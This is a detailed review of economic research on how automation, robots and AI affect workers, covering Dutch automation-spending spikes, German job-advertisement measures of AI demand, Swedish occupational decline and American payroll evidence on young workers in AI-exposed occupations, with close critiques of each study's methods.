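Dauth and colleagues could tell which German industries bought robots, but not which employers did. Statistics Netherlands asks firms every year what they spend on automation, and researchers can link the answers to records of employees' pay and benefits. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*, use the linked data to follow workers whose employer suddenly spent far more on automation than usual. Over five years, these workers lost on average 9 per cent of one year's earnings, which the economists attribute to fewer days in work.

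### Spikes in automation spending

The survey asks about payments to outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems or automated customer service. It covers service firms as well as factories, but it does not record which technology a firm bought. *Post-Automation Workforce Dynamics in (Non-)Multinationals* (Roesch, 2024), which uses later years of the same survey, notes that the technologies include customer databases and planning software. "Automation" here therefore covers more than machines that replace people.

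A warehouse can't install a third of a sorting system or easily undo the purchase, so firms tend to wait and then pay for the whole project at once. In a draft of their paper, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) count a year as a spike if a firm's inflation-adjusted automation spending is at least three times its average in all its other years. A firm that usually spends €30,000 a year but spends €100,000 in 2005 has a spike that year. If a firm has several spikes, the economists use the largest.

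In the draft, 10,422 of 35,567 firms had at least one spike between 2000 and 2016, and four-fifths of those had exactly one. The published version uses 35,580 firms with around 5 million workers a year, according to *Automation and Employment* (2025), a summary by the Public Policy Institute, a Portuguese research centre.

### Comparing firms that automate now with firms that automate later

In the Dutch data, employment grew about 2 percentage points a year faster at firms with a spike in automation spending than at firms without one, so workers at those firms might have done better than others even if automation harmed them. Bessen and colleagues therefore compare workers whose firm has a spike with workers whose firm has one at least five years later.

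Suppose one warehouse has its spike in 2005 and another in 2011. The economists take people who had worked at either warehouse for at least three years by the end of 2004 and follow them from 2002 to 2009. They compare people in the same sector who were in the same pay band in each of the three years before the spike, and include worker fixed effects.

The method assumes that, without the spike, earnings in the two groups would have moved in parallel. The year in which a firm automates must be unrelated to anything else that changes its workers' prospects, even if the decision to automate isn't random. If the first warehouse automated in 2005 because it had just lost its largest customer, the estimated effect of the new machines would include layoffs that would have happened anyway.

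Flat trends before the automation spike are weaker evidence for this assumption than they usually are in an event study. The economists chose comparison workers with similar pay in each of the three years before the spike, so the two groups' earnings in those years had to be similar. The sample also includes only people who stayed at their firm during those years, so neither group has any departures before the spike.

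In further checks, the loss hardly changes when the economists also match firms on their earlier employment growth, or when they drop firms that went through a merger, takeover or restructuring. It shrinks somewhat when they drop firms that had recently hired someone into the top tenth of earners, who may have been a new manager. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from new management rather than new technology.

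### What the workers lost

In the 2020 draft, annual earnings were 1 per cent lower than in the comparison group in the year of the spike, and the gap widened by half a point a year to reach 3 per cent four years later. The losses over these five years add up to 10 per cent of a year's earnings, or about €4,000. The total was about 8 per cent in the first version of the paper, then titled *Automatic Reaction*, and 11 per cent in a September 2019 draft under the same title (Bessen, Goos and colleagues 2019). The published figure is 9 per cent.

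Workers became more likely to leave, though not all at once. Four years after the automation spike, 12.5 per cent of those still at an automating firm left within the year, against 8.8 per cent in the comparison group. The economists found no clear effect on the daily wages of people in work, and concluded that the lost earnings came mainly from time without a job.

The draft's figures suggest that time out of work explains only part of the earnings loss. Over the five years, affected workers spent about 13 more days out of work, which is 3.6 per cent of a year, but they lost 10 per cent of a year's earnings. Daily pay about 1.3 per cent lower in each year would account for the rest. A fall that small is easy to miss. The Dutch records count days rather than hours, so it could also reflect shorter working days.

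Roesch uses hourly wages from 2010 to 2021 and applies almost the same design to 22,344 firms. At domestic firms, the hourly pay of workers who stayed was 1.4 per cent lower than in the comparison group by the fourth year, close to the missing amount. At multinationals, which employ about half the workers in these data, it was 1.6 per cent higher. Automation also raised the share of workers who had left by the fourth year, by 24 percentage points at multinationals and 11 at domestic firms. The pay gain at multinationals may therefore partly reflect which workers they kept.

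In the 2020 draft, affected workers received about €600 more in benefits over five years, or 15 per cent of the income they lost. They were also slightly more likely to retire early, and 2 per cent had done so by the fourth year instead of 1.7 per cent. Few became self-employed. The Dutch records cover self-employment, unlike the German employment registers.

The published version finds larger losses for older workers, those with mid-level education and those in smaller firms. In the draft, workers with less than three years at the firm lost nothing on average. They may have adapted more easily, but firms planning to automate may also have hired people who suited the new system.

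Bessen and colleagues applied the same method to spikes in computer spending and found no significant loss of earnings. This counts against the idea that any large purchase is simply a sign of a firm in upheaval. The result may not tell us much about software, though, because the survey's computer category excludes it.

### How automation differs from a mass layoff

Research on mass layoffs typically covers firms that dismiss at least 30 per cent of their staff at once. Workers who lose their jobs this way often earn less in their next job. Bessen and colleagues cite studies that found this in the Netherlands, but argue that automation is more gradual and displaces far fewer people.

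The 9 per cent loss is an average over everyone who worked at the Dutch firms before the spike, including those who stayed. Studies of layoffs usually follow the people who lost their jobs, so their estimates are not directly comparable. Roesch estimates that 11 percentage points more workers left domestic firms, which he says is in line with what Bessen and colleagues found. If those extra leavers bore the whole loss, each would have lost about 80 per cent of a year's earnings over five years (9 ÷ 0.11). The figure would be lower if the workers who stayed also lost pay, but the small average is compatible with heavy losses for a minority.

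### Do automating firms grow or shrink?

Dutch studies find both gains and losses in employment at firms that automate. *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) finds that automating firms grow faster than others, but that their employment growth slows markedly around a spike in automation spending. The Public Policy Institute reports that, in the published worker study, firms with fewer than 500 workers employed about 20 per cent fewer people four years after a spike, while larger firms showed no clear fall. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) also uses Dutch registers, but compares firms that import robots with similar firms that do not. It estimates that the importers produce about 15 per cent more and employ 4 per cent more people.

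Most studies of individual firms, including research on Spain, Canada and Denmark, also find that adopters grow, partly at their rivals' expense. The dispute is sharpest in France, where three research teams reached different results:

- Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that firms with robots expanded overall but employed fewer production workers.
- Aghion, Antonin, Bunel and Jaravel found job gains even for unskilled production workers.
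- Bonfiglioli, Crinò, Fadinger and Gancia found that employment fell at firms that adopted robots when they used an instrument or an event study.

The choice of measure probably explains part of the gap between the first two. Aghion and colleagues used investment in industrial equipment, which includes machines that still need an operator. A furniture maker that buys a robot to sand table tops needs fewer sanders, but one that buys ordinary saws for a second production line needs more people to run them. A measure that counts both purchases as automation tends to show a better outcome for production workers than one that counts only the robot.

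The type of technology can't explain why the first and third teams disagree, since both studied robots. Their choice of comparison seems to matter more, because firms that buy robots are often growing already. Comparing the same firm before and after the purchase, or using an instrumental variable, removes some of this growth from the estimate.

Researchers commonly use imports to detect automation, but imports miss most automation outside factories. In their 2020 draft, Bessen and colleagues compared their spending measure with imports of automated machinery for 30,280 Dutch firms, expressing both as percentages of firms' total costs.

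| Sector | Automation services | Imported automated machines |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Transport and storage | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Wholesale and retail | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Information and communication | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Professional and technical services | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Import data also misclassify firms that buy robots from domestic suppliers, so a Dutch factory with a Dutch-made robot counts as having none. Acemoglu and colleagues treat a firm as an adopter once its robot imports since 2009 exceed about €2,500, although a robot can cost $50,000 to $100,000 with installation. Some firms just above that threshold probably bought only a minor device, though other thresholds gave similar results.

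Portugal makes almost no automation equipment, so the domestic-supplier problem does not arise in its import data. Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, links Portuguese employment registers to customs data and compares firms after a spike in imports of automated machines with firms that had their spike later. Small firms created jobs and large firms cut them. The average effect is a gain when every firm counts equally, because most firms are small, but a 17 per cent fall in hours when firms are weighted by the hours their staff worked, because large firms employ most people. Tiedtke suggests that weighting explains why earlier studies disagree.

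It can't explain the whole disagreement, because the Dutch results by firm size point the other way, with smaller firms cutting jobs after a spike. The Portuguese study counts machines, while the Dutch survey counts services and software, and these may suit different kinds of firms. Roesch finds that among Dutch firms, spikes in machinery investment raised separations only slightly, and less than spikes in automation spending did, so the choice of measure seems to matter even within one country.

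### Growth in the firm, losses in some jobs

A firm can hire more people while some of its existing workers lose out. Acemoglu and colleagues separate workers whose tasks robots can do, such as those in routine manual jobs, from everyone else at the firm. After a firm adopts robots, hourly wages are 5.4 per cent lower for the first group and 3.4 per cent higher for the second. Workers in the first group also work fewer hours and are less likely to stay in work.

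With worker fixed effects, the wage effects shrink to a loss of 1 per cent and a gain of 1.5 per cent. Much of the original gap existed because firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in jobs robots can't do. Without records that follow the same worker over time, economists would mistake this difference in hiring for an effect of robots.

Differences in recruitment are also the main problem in interpreting German survey evidence. Genz, Gregory and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Workers Adjust When Firms Adopt New Technologies?*, had interviewers telephone managers at 2,032 German establishments in 2016. The managers estimated how their equipment divided between three levels of technology, for 2016 and, from memory, for 2011:

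- non-digital tools, such as drills and copying machines
- older digital tools, such as computers and industrial robots
- connected systems that work autonomously, such as smart factories and analytic tools for big data

The economists linked the answers to the employment biographies of 172,714 people who worked at these establishments in 2011. Between 2011 and 2016, 49 per cent of establishments invested mainly in the older digital tools and 22 per cent in the newest systems. The remaining 29 per cent invested mainly in non-digital tools and serve as the comparison group.

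Workers who stayed at establishments with older digital tools spent more days in employment over the five years and earned more in total. Those at establishments with the newest systems had faster wage growth, but not more days in work or clearly higher total earnings. The gains were mostly in service firms, and experts in IT-related jobs benefited most. New hiring also shifted towards IT occupations and younger applicants.

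These results are more favourable than the Dutch ones, but they are weaker evidence about what technology caused. In 2011, the adopting establishments already had better-qualified, better-paid workers with more stable careers. The economists control for many such differences, but they compare adopters with non-adopters, not with later adopters, so they can't rule out that the adopters would have done better anyway. The headline gains also apply to people who stayed with their employer, whereas much of the Dutch loss fell on people who left. The older digital category also combines office computers and robots. If computers do workers no harm, as Bessen and colleagues found, a gain in this category is little evidence about the effect of robots.

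### Careers in occupations that shrink

A study that follows a firm's workers for five years misses harm that builds up more slowly. When an occupation shrinks over decades, some people leave it early, others stay and earn less, and few of them ever go through a single event at one employer. Researchers can use Sweden's registers to follow these people for most of their careers.

*Individual consequences of occupational decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) groups Swedish workers by their starting occupation and adds up their earnings from 1986 to 2013, whatever job they did later. It compares people whose starting occupation went on to shrink with similar people whose occupation did not. For example, two 30-year-olds might have the same schooling, pay and test scores in 1986, but only one works in an occupation that later loses most of its jobs. The records include measures of cognitive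 and non-cognitive skills. These measures matter because less able workers may be more likely to start out in occupations that decline.

Workers may also have seen the decline coming, in which case those still in a shrinking occupation in 1986 might have been the ones with the fewest alternatives. An earlier version by Edin, Evans and colleagues (2019) uses forecasts of employment in each occupation to isolate unexpected declines.

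The average loss was 2 to 5 per cent of cumulative earnings over the 28 years, or 0.6 to 1.4 years of average pay. The published version gives this range as an upper limit. The Dutch workers lost 9 per cent of one year's earnings over five years, which is about 1.8 per cent of their earnings in that period. The two studies therefore suggest losses of a similar order, although the Dutch workers' losses were still growing when the study stopped following them.

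The Swedish loss came from lower earnings while in work, fewer years of employment, and more time in unemployment and retraining. The lower earnings are relevant to Autor and Thompson's finding that pay did not fall in American occupations that lost tasks. That may be because the averages leave out people who moved to other jobs. Edin and colleagues keep such people in their sample and do find losses. Their study supports this explanation but does not prove it, because it covers Sweden rather than the United States and counts occupations that shrank for any reason, including trade.

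On average, workers made up for much of the loss, most likely by moving to other jobs. Those who started among the lowest paid in their occupation lost considerably more. In the 2020 Dutch draft, losses were also somewhat larger for people who earned little for their age. When employers need fewer people, they may keep their most productive staff longest, and those workers probably also find it easiest to change jobs. If so, the people with the least to fall back on lose more than the average suggests.

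## What can the text of job advertisements add to register data on AI?

Germany's registers have no counterpart to the Dutch survey of automation spending, and an accounting clerk's record looks the same whether or not her office has bought an AI system. Job advertisements can fill part of this gap. Some firms that build AI into their work advertise for people who know machine learning or speech recognition, and each advertisement gives an occupation, a place and a date. Researchers can then use the registers to see what happened to people who already worked in the same occupation and commuting zone.

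For 2017 to 2023, Storm and colleagues combined the 2 per cent sample of employment biographies with 7.7 million online advertisements, which a data company collected daily from job boards, company websites and recruiters.

### From a text to a measure of exposure

The economists trained a language model to divide each advertisement into sections, and kept only the passages about the duties and requirements of the job, so an advertisement does not count merely because the firm describes itself as a pioneer of AI. They searched these passages for 275 terms, such as "machine learning" and "lidar". A worker's exposure is the share of advertisements in her local labour market that year that contain at least one of these terms.

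If employers around Nuremberg post 200 advertisements for accounting staff in a year and two ask for AI skills, every accountant in the area has an exposure of 1 per cent, even if their own employer has no interest in AI.

The share of job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from about 1 per cent in 2017 to 1.5 per cent in 2021, then fell back to 1 per cent in 2023. That year, only 16 per cent of local labour markets had any such advertisements.

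The measure is noisy in a single market. With 131 occupations and 141 commuting zones, the data contain about 60 advertisements per market and year on average. In a market of that size, one extra AI advertisement raises the share of AI advertisements by 1.7 percentage points, almost three times the average worker's exposure of 0.6 per cent. Storm and colleagues remove much of this noise with a leave-one-out instrument, like the one in the tightness research, which averages over the other regions.

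### Why each group of occupations gets its own year effects

In the simpler version of the estimate, with fixed effects for workers, regions, occupations and years, a doubling of the AI share raises annual earnings by 0.7 per cent. Storm and colleagues checked this result with a placebo test that related AI demand in 2017 to earnings in 2012, AI demand in 2018 to earnings in 2013, and so on. The estimate was again positive. Advertisements from 2017 cannot have raised pay in 2012, so earnings must already have been growing faster in the occupations where firms later asked for AI skills.

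The economists therefore added occupation-by-year effects, which give each broad group of occupations a separate baseline in every year. For example, the German classification puts accounting in the same group as insurance and financial services, so the estimate compares accountants with insurance staff in the same year. Anything that raised pay throughout the group no longer affects the result. The placebo estimate is then no longer distinguishable from zero, but the main estimates also shrink almost to zero. A doubling of the AI share is associated with 0.01 per cent higher earnings and a tenth of a day more in work each year.

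The stricter comparison also removes any effect of AI that a whole group shares. The four main IT occupations belong to one group, and between 3 and 10.5 per cent of their advertisements list AI skills. If AI made all IT staff more valuable at once, the year effects would absorb the gain. The finding of no average effect means only that workers in occupations with faster-growing AI demand did no better or worse than those in closely related occupations.

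### What a doubling means

The results differ between skill levels, which the average does not show. The table shows the change associated with a doubling of the AI share at each level, with occupation-by-year effects included.

| Skill level | Average AI share, per cent | What a doubling adds per 1,000 advertisements | Annual earnings, per cent | Days employed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 0.10 | 1.0 | −0.33 | −0.2 |
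| Professionals | 0.34 | 3.4 | −0.29 | +0.1 |
| Specialists | 0.96 | 9.6 | +0.13 | +0.6 |
| Experts | 1.45 | 14.5 | +0.65 | +0.9 |

The earnings estimate for specialists and the days estimate for professionals are too small to distinguish from zero. For experts, a gain of 0.65 per cent is worth about €400 a year.

A "doubling" here is a fixed increase in percentage points, equal to the average share for that skill level. For experts it is 1.45 points, whether the share in their market starts at zero or at 10 per cent. For helpers it is 0.1 points, or one more advertisement in a thousand.

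These changes are small, and the AI share in Germany did not even double. Across all jobs, it rose by about half between 2017 and 2021. If it rose by half for experts too, their earnings rose by about 0.3 per cent, and that gain disappeared when the share fell back.

The estimate for helpers is hard to interpret as an effect of AI, because it would mean that one more AI advertisement per thousand lowers the earnings of every helper in the market by a third of a per cent. The few helper occupations where such advertisements appear were more likely changing for other reasons.

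### How solid is the gain for experts?

Many experts earn more than the ceiling up to which employers report pay, so the estimate depends partly on imputed wages. Storm and colleagues replaced these with the capped amounts in the simpler version for all workers. The gain of 0.7 per cent then became a loss of 0.2 per cent, in a sample 11 per cent smaller. They conclude that the gains go to the highest earners, whose pay is capped in the registers. That is plausible, but it means the gains appear mainly in the part of pay that researchers have to estimate.

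The standard errors are probably also too small. The main estimates treat 2.4 million yearly observations as independent, but the instrument is almost the same for everyone in an occupation in a given year, so it has only about 900 distinct values (131 occupations × 7 years). The placebo test allows for correlation within each market, and its standard error for earnings is about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.02 in the main estimate, though the test also covers fewer years. If the standard error for experts grew in the same proportion, their gain might no longer be clearly different from zero.

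The link with earnings also depends on the kind of AI that firms wanted. Storm and colleagues distinguish methods, such as machine learning, from applications, such as autonomous driving and fraud detection. A doubling of demand for applications is associated with 1.75 per cent higher earnings for experts, compared with 0.3 per cent for methods. Several of the most common application terms concern self-driving cars, so part of the gain may reflect carmakers competing for engineers.

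It is also unclear which experts gain most. Storm and colleagues write that experts in fields such as accounting gain more than those in the most analytic occupations, such as software development, but their estimates add up to 1.4 per cent for each group.

### The lowest earners

A doubling of the AI share is associated with 3.9 per cent lower earnings and eight fewer days of work a year among the lowest-earning tenth of workers, but with 2.5 per cent higher earnings and five more days among the highest-earning tenth.

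Storm and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that, because they sort workers by observed annual earnings, the outcome they want to explain. For example, a clerk on €100 a day earns €36,500 in a full year, which puts her in the fifth group. If she loses her job after 200 days, she earns €20,000 and falls into the lowest group. If the sorting uses each year's earnings, the lowest group will contain many people who worked fewer days than usual, regardless of any effect of AI. Sorting workers by their pay before 2017 would avoid most of this problem.

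The sample also leaves out people with no full-time pay, so if a worker is unemployed all year, the data do not include that drop in days worked. This would make any displacement look smaller.

### Do the advertisements show new tasks?

The same texts can show whether AI changes the other skills a job requires. Storm and colleagues count how often about 9,500 of these skills appear in each market's advertisements. They measure the reinstatement effect as the growth in emerging skills minus the decline in fading ones.

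A doubling of the AI share is associated with 0.047 more analytic requirements per advertisement and slightly fewer manual ones. The average advertisement lists 3.2 analytic requirements, so the increase is about 1.5 per cent. Storm and colleagues describe it as nearly one and a half times the average, which looks like a mistake.

They then multiply a gain of 0.17 per cent by 4.7 to estimate that these new analytic tasks add about 0.8 per cent to earnings. But if both estimates use the same units, the 0.17 per cent applies to one extra requirement per advertisement, and the gain would be 0.17 × 0.047, or 0.008 per cent. The evidence that the shift towards analytic work raised pay is therefore weak, though the shift itself may well be real.

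### Asking for AI skills and using AI

An office that subscribes to bookkeeping software with AI features does not need to hire a machine-learning engineer, but the software company does. Advertisements are therefore better evidence of who develops and adapts AI than of who uses it. Surveys cited by Storm and colleagues put the share of German firms using AI at 6 per cent in 2019 and 13 per cent in 2023. The share of advertisements that listed AI skills fell during the second half of that period, so by this measure demand for these skills was weakening while AI use was spreading.

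The data also end in 2023, before most use of chatbots. Storm and colleagues found so little demand for generative AI skills that they describe their results as applying to earlier AI. We can therefore learn little from these results about how language models affect office work.

Online advertisements also lean towards skilled jobs. The data contain more than five times as many advertisements for software developers (442,000) as for cleaners (80,400), although Germany does not have five times as many developers as cleaners. When Storm and colleagues weighted occupations by their actual employment, the trend in AI demand looked much the same. The number of advertisements also followed the official vacancy survey through the pandemic, falling by 30 per cent while the survey's count fell by 40 per cent. These checks support the national trend, but they do not show that the AI share is accurate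 in a small market.

### Evidence from individual workplaces

A market-level measure of AI exposure gives workers the same value whether or not their employer wants AI skills. Peede and Stops (2024), in *Artificial intelligence technologies, skills demand and employment*, avoid this by linking each advertisement to the workplace that posted it. Their advertisements come from the Federal Employment Agency's job board, so they cover only registered vacancies, which make up 40 to 50 per cent of all vacancies.

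The AI share in these data rose from about 0.02 per cent in 2015 to 0.22 per cent in 2019, far below the 1 per cent that Storm and colleagues measured in 2017. The two teams used different word lists and sources, and a gap this large is a reason not to rely much on the level of either measure.

Peede and Stops relate a workplace's AI share in 2015 to its employment growth over the next four years, holding constant its size, industry, region and mix of occupations. They find no effect on total employment. Expert-level jobs grew by 0.13 percentage points more for each additional point of AI share, but the estimate is imprecise and is no longer distinguishable from zero when IT and professional services are excluded.

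Workplaces that advertised for AI skills posted about ten vacancies in 2015 and had about 80 expert-level staff on average. If one of those ten vacancies asked for AI skills, the AI share was 10 per cent, which implies 1.3 percentage points more growth in expert-level staff, or about one job. The extra growth may be little more than the hiring of the AI specialist the workplace advertised for.

The finding of no total effect is also weaker than the sample of over 33,000 workplaces suggests. AI vacancies made up 0.02 per cent of roughly 298,000 vacancies, or about 60, so only a few dozen workplaces can have had any AI demand in 2015. Peede and Stops treat their measure as a lower bound on AI activity, because firms may retrain staff or buy the technology from a supplier.

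### The earlier American result

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, reached a less reassuring conclusion for American workplaces between 2010 and 2018. Workplaces more exposed to AI later advertised for more AI specialists and for fewer people in all other jobs. They left out the industries that produce AI and calculated each workplace's exposure from its earlier mix of occupations, using scores for how well AI could do the tasks.

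Their model shows when this should happen:

change in non-AI employment = [−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π] × exposure

Exposure is the share of a workplace's tasks that AI can take over, and π is the proportion by which AI lowers the cost of those tasks. ρ is how much of the cost saving is passed on to customers as lower prices, and ε is how strongly customers respond to price. The first −1 is the displacement effect, and the rest is the productivity effect. Suppose AI takes over 10 per cent of a call centre's tasks at 30 per cent lower cost, the centre passes on the whole saving (ρ = 1), and ε is 2. Employment then falls by [−1 + (2 − 1) × 0.3] × 10, or 7 per cent. For employment to hold steady, ε would have to be about 4.3.

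Acemoglu and colleagues found the fall in hiring with two of their three exposure scores, most consistently with one. They found no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations and industries, and concluded that AI use was still too small to have a detectable effect at that level.

The American and German results may differ because the American outcome is the number of advertisements, while Peede and Stops count employees. If a third of staff leave each year, as in Germany, a 10 per cent cut in hiring lowers employment by only about 3 per cent in the first year. Exposure scores also include workplaces that could use AI but never did. The data end four years before ChatGPT's release, so the results describe an earlier period.

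### When the advertisements themselves change

Firms can respond to generative AI by rewriting the job, which raises a new difficulty. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to extract the tasks from 9.4 million American advertisements posted between January 2021 and June 2025. The model also classified whether generative AI could greatly shorten each task, which gives every advertisement its own exposure score.

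They then split the change in average exposure into the part that comes from hiring for different jobs and the part that comes from different tasks in the same job. As an invented example, let half of all advertisements be for clerks, with an exposure of 0.6, and half for nurses, with 0.2. The average is 0.4. Later only 40 per cent are for clerks, whose exposure has fallen to 0.5, and the average is 0.32. The fall of 0.08 has three parts:

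- fewer clerks, at the old exposure: −0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.04
- rewritten clerical jobs, at the old share: 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05
- both changes together: (−0.1) × (−0.1) = +0.01

From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, shifts in hiring explain 52 per cent of the fall in exposure, and rewritten tasks explain 39.5 per cent. Research that gives each occupation one permanent exposure score would miss the effect of rewritten tasks.

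Generative AI may not have caused either part. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology would also have shifted advertisements away from exposed jobs. The wording of advertisements can change while the work stays the same, for example if recruiters draft them with a chatbot. Employers also use some phrases by habit. LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), a brief on 75 million advertisements from Germany and three neighbouring countries, reports that about 87 per cent of them ask for social skills such as communication and teamwork.

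Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, estimates that up to 21 per cent of job advertisements may be "ghost jobs", for which the employer has no current or imminent opening. Firms may post them to build a reserve of applicants, since an extra advertisement costs almost nothing. The estimate comes from 269,347 interview reviews on Glassdoor, which a language model classified by whether they suggested a ghost job. It is rough because applicants cannot know why they heard nothing back, and those who never got an interview are not in the data.

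Ghost jobs can distort the share of advertisements that ask for AI skills, because Ng finds more of them in larger firms and specialised fields, where AI advertisements are also concentrated. Suppose 20 of 1,000 advertisements ask for AI skills, a share of 2 per cent. If a fifth of both AI and other advertisements are ghost jobs, 16 of the 800 real openings ask for AI skills, which is still 2 per cent. If 40 per cent of the AI advertisements and 20 per cent of the others are ghost jobs, the true share is 12 out of 796, or 1.5 per cent. Estimates that follow markets over time would be distorted if the gap between these two rates widened, for instance because firms advertised AI posts to impress investors.

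*How can we better measure the demand for AI and other skills* (Janssen, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that links online advertisements to German social security records. With such a link, researchers could see whether an employer that advertised for a machine-learning engineer hired anyone in that occupation over the following months.

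## Has employment of young workers fallen in occupations exposed to generative AI?

The advertisements that Storm and colleagues analysed stop in 2023, but American payroll records run to June 2026. The payroll records show that the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to generative AI has fallen by about 11 per cent since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Swedish registers show a smaller decline, and Finnish and Norwegian registers show no clear one. Economists disagree about how much of the American decline AI has caused.

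### From a task list to an exposure score

Many of these studies use a score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. It starts from O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks of each occupation. A task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with equally good results. The model may manage this alone or only with additional software. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, explain the version that they and the main American study use, for which GPT-4 rated the tasks:

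score = share of tasks exposed to a language model alone + 0.5 × share exposed only with additional software

Suppose an accounting clerk has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for three of them, such as writing payment reminders. It could also halve the time for four others, such as matching payments to invoices, but only if the firm connected the chatbot to its accounts. The remaining three, such as opening the post, would take as long as before. The four tasks that need the connection count half, so the clerk's score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

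Economists then rank occupations by exposure score and divide them into fifths. Cleaners and construction workers have low scores, while software developers, bookkeepers and receptionists have high ones.

This score describes what a language model could do, while an index from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tracks what people ask Claude to do. The index matches millions of conversations to O*NET tasks and separates automation, where the user hands over the task, from augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together.

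Researchers outside the United States have to match these scores to their own occupation codes. For example, the 923 American occupations become 410 in the Finnish data. Rough matching puts some jobs in the wrong fifth, which tends to make the fifths look more alike than they are.

### A gap of 19 per cent

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. About 30 per cent of the records have no job title, and where possible they fill it in from the same worker's records in other months.

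| Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11 |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10 |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | −2 |
| Ages 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | +10 |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4 |
| All ages, all occupations | +6 |

Employment of young workers is 11 per cent below its November 2022 level in the exposed fifths of occupations and 10 per cent above it in the other fifths. Employment in the exposed fifths is therefore 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

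The 19 per cent is a relative effect, not the share of jobs lost. The exposed fifths of occupations held 57 per cent of the age group's jobs in 2022, so the fall in those occupations cut the age group's employment by about 6 per cent, and growth in other occupations offset about 4 of those 6 points. A graduate who takes a job in a hotel instead of an accounts office widens the gap twice, because employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group.

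The gap has grown, but by less than the difference between the study's successive headline figures. Two earlier versions reported declines of 13 and then 16 per cent, from a regression that compared occupations within the same firm. The regression's estimates changed when the data were later improved, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise the simple division above. By that measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

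Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. The difference was 5 points for ages 26 to 30. For older groups, it ranged from 1 point lower to 3 points higher, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Hiring fell and base pay hardly moved

Firms did not let young workers in exposed occupations go more often. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed fifths of occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed. But after 2022 a gap opened between the two groups' hiring rates. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that suggests more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

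Pay differs little between exposed and other occupations, both for young workers who stayed at a firm and for new hires. That fits the German evidence that firms adjust jobs more than pay when the labour market changes. But the data cover only base salaries, and firms may well cut bonuses and commissions first.

Pay could also stay steady if labour supply fell enough to offset weaker demand. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite a Swiss study in which young people looked at fewer apprenticeship vacancies after ChatGPT's release, particularly in occupations that demand language and thinking skills. The number of signed contracts did not fall immediately, but the quality of applicants for the most exposed apprenticeships declined.

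The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relate each occupation's employment growth to Anthropic's measures of automation and augmentation in Claude conversations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. This association weakens steadily with age. Augmentation has no clear association with young people's employment and a slightly positive one with that of workers over 40. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern. However, the measures cover only Claude's users, and Claude itself classifies which conversations count as automation.

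### The check in government records

The Census Bureau's *You're (not) Hired* uses official records instead of data from one company's clients, but it measures exposure by industry and state, not by occupation. In the most exposed fifth of industry-state combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Reduced hiring explains most of the fall, and the association between exposure and lower employment appears in most sectors of the economy.

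The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce was smaller. For example, if a group shrinks from 100 young workers to 88 and its quarterly hires fall from 30 to 26, the hiring rate is still about 30 per cent, even though hires have fallen by 13 per cent.

Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, when few firms can have reorganised their work around it, so the timing is odd if AI was the cause. Employers may have hired less in anticipation, but other changes in late 2022 could also explain the fall.

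### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

In the payroll records, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as office work held up better in the pandemic. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, and the fall began more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

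Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the relative position of exposed occupations had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the first 13 points of the fall, but not the next 17.

Their reply addresses the pandemic but not the possibility of a longer decline with some other cause. Employment fell 13 points in about 29 months before ChatGPT, or 0.45 points a month, and 17 points in the 43 months after, or 0.40 points a month. On average, then, the decline did not speed up when the technology arrived.

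### Interest rates and the hiring slowdown

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. EIG's *Monthly Multiplier*, a newsletter from an American policy institute, summarises research that attributes young workers' weak employment to these increases. Job postings in exposed fields started falling six months before ChatGPT's release for both junior and senior roles, and junior postings then stabilised faster.

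Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the 18-point gap by controlling for how strongly each occupation has responded to rates in the past. The gap did not change. The most rate-sensitive occupations include construction, where AI exposure is low, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. However, the measure of rate sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may be a poor guide to software firms. According to the Census Bureau study, monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the 12-point relative decline it found, or about 3 points.

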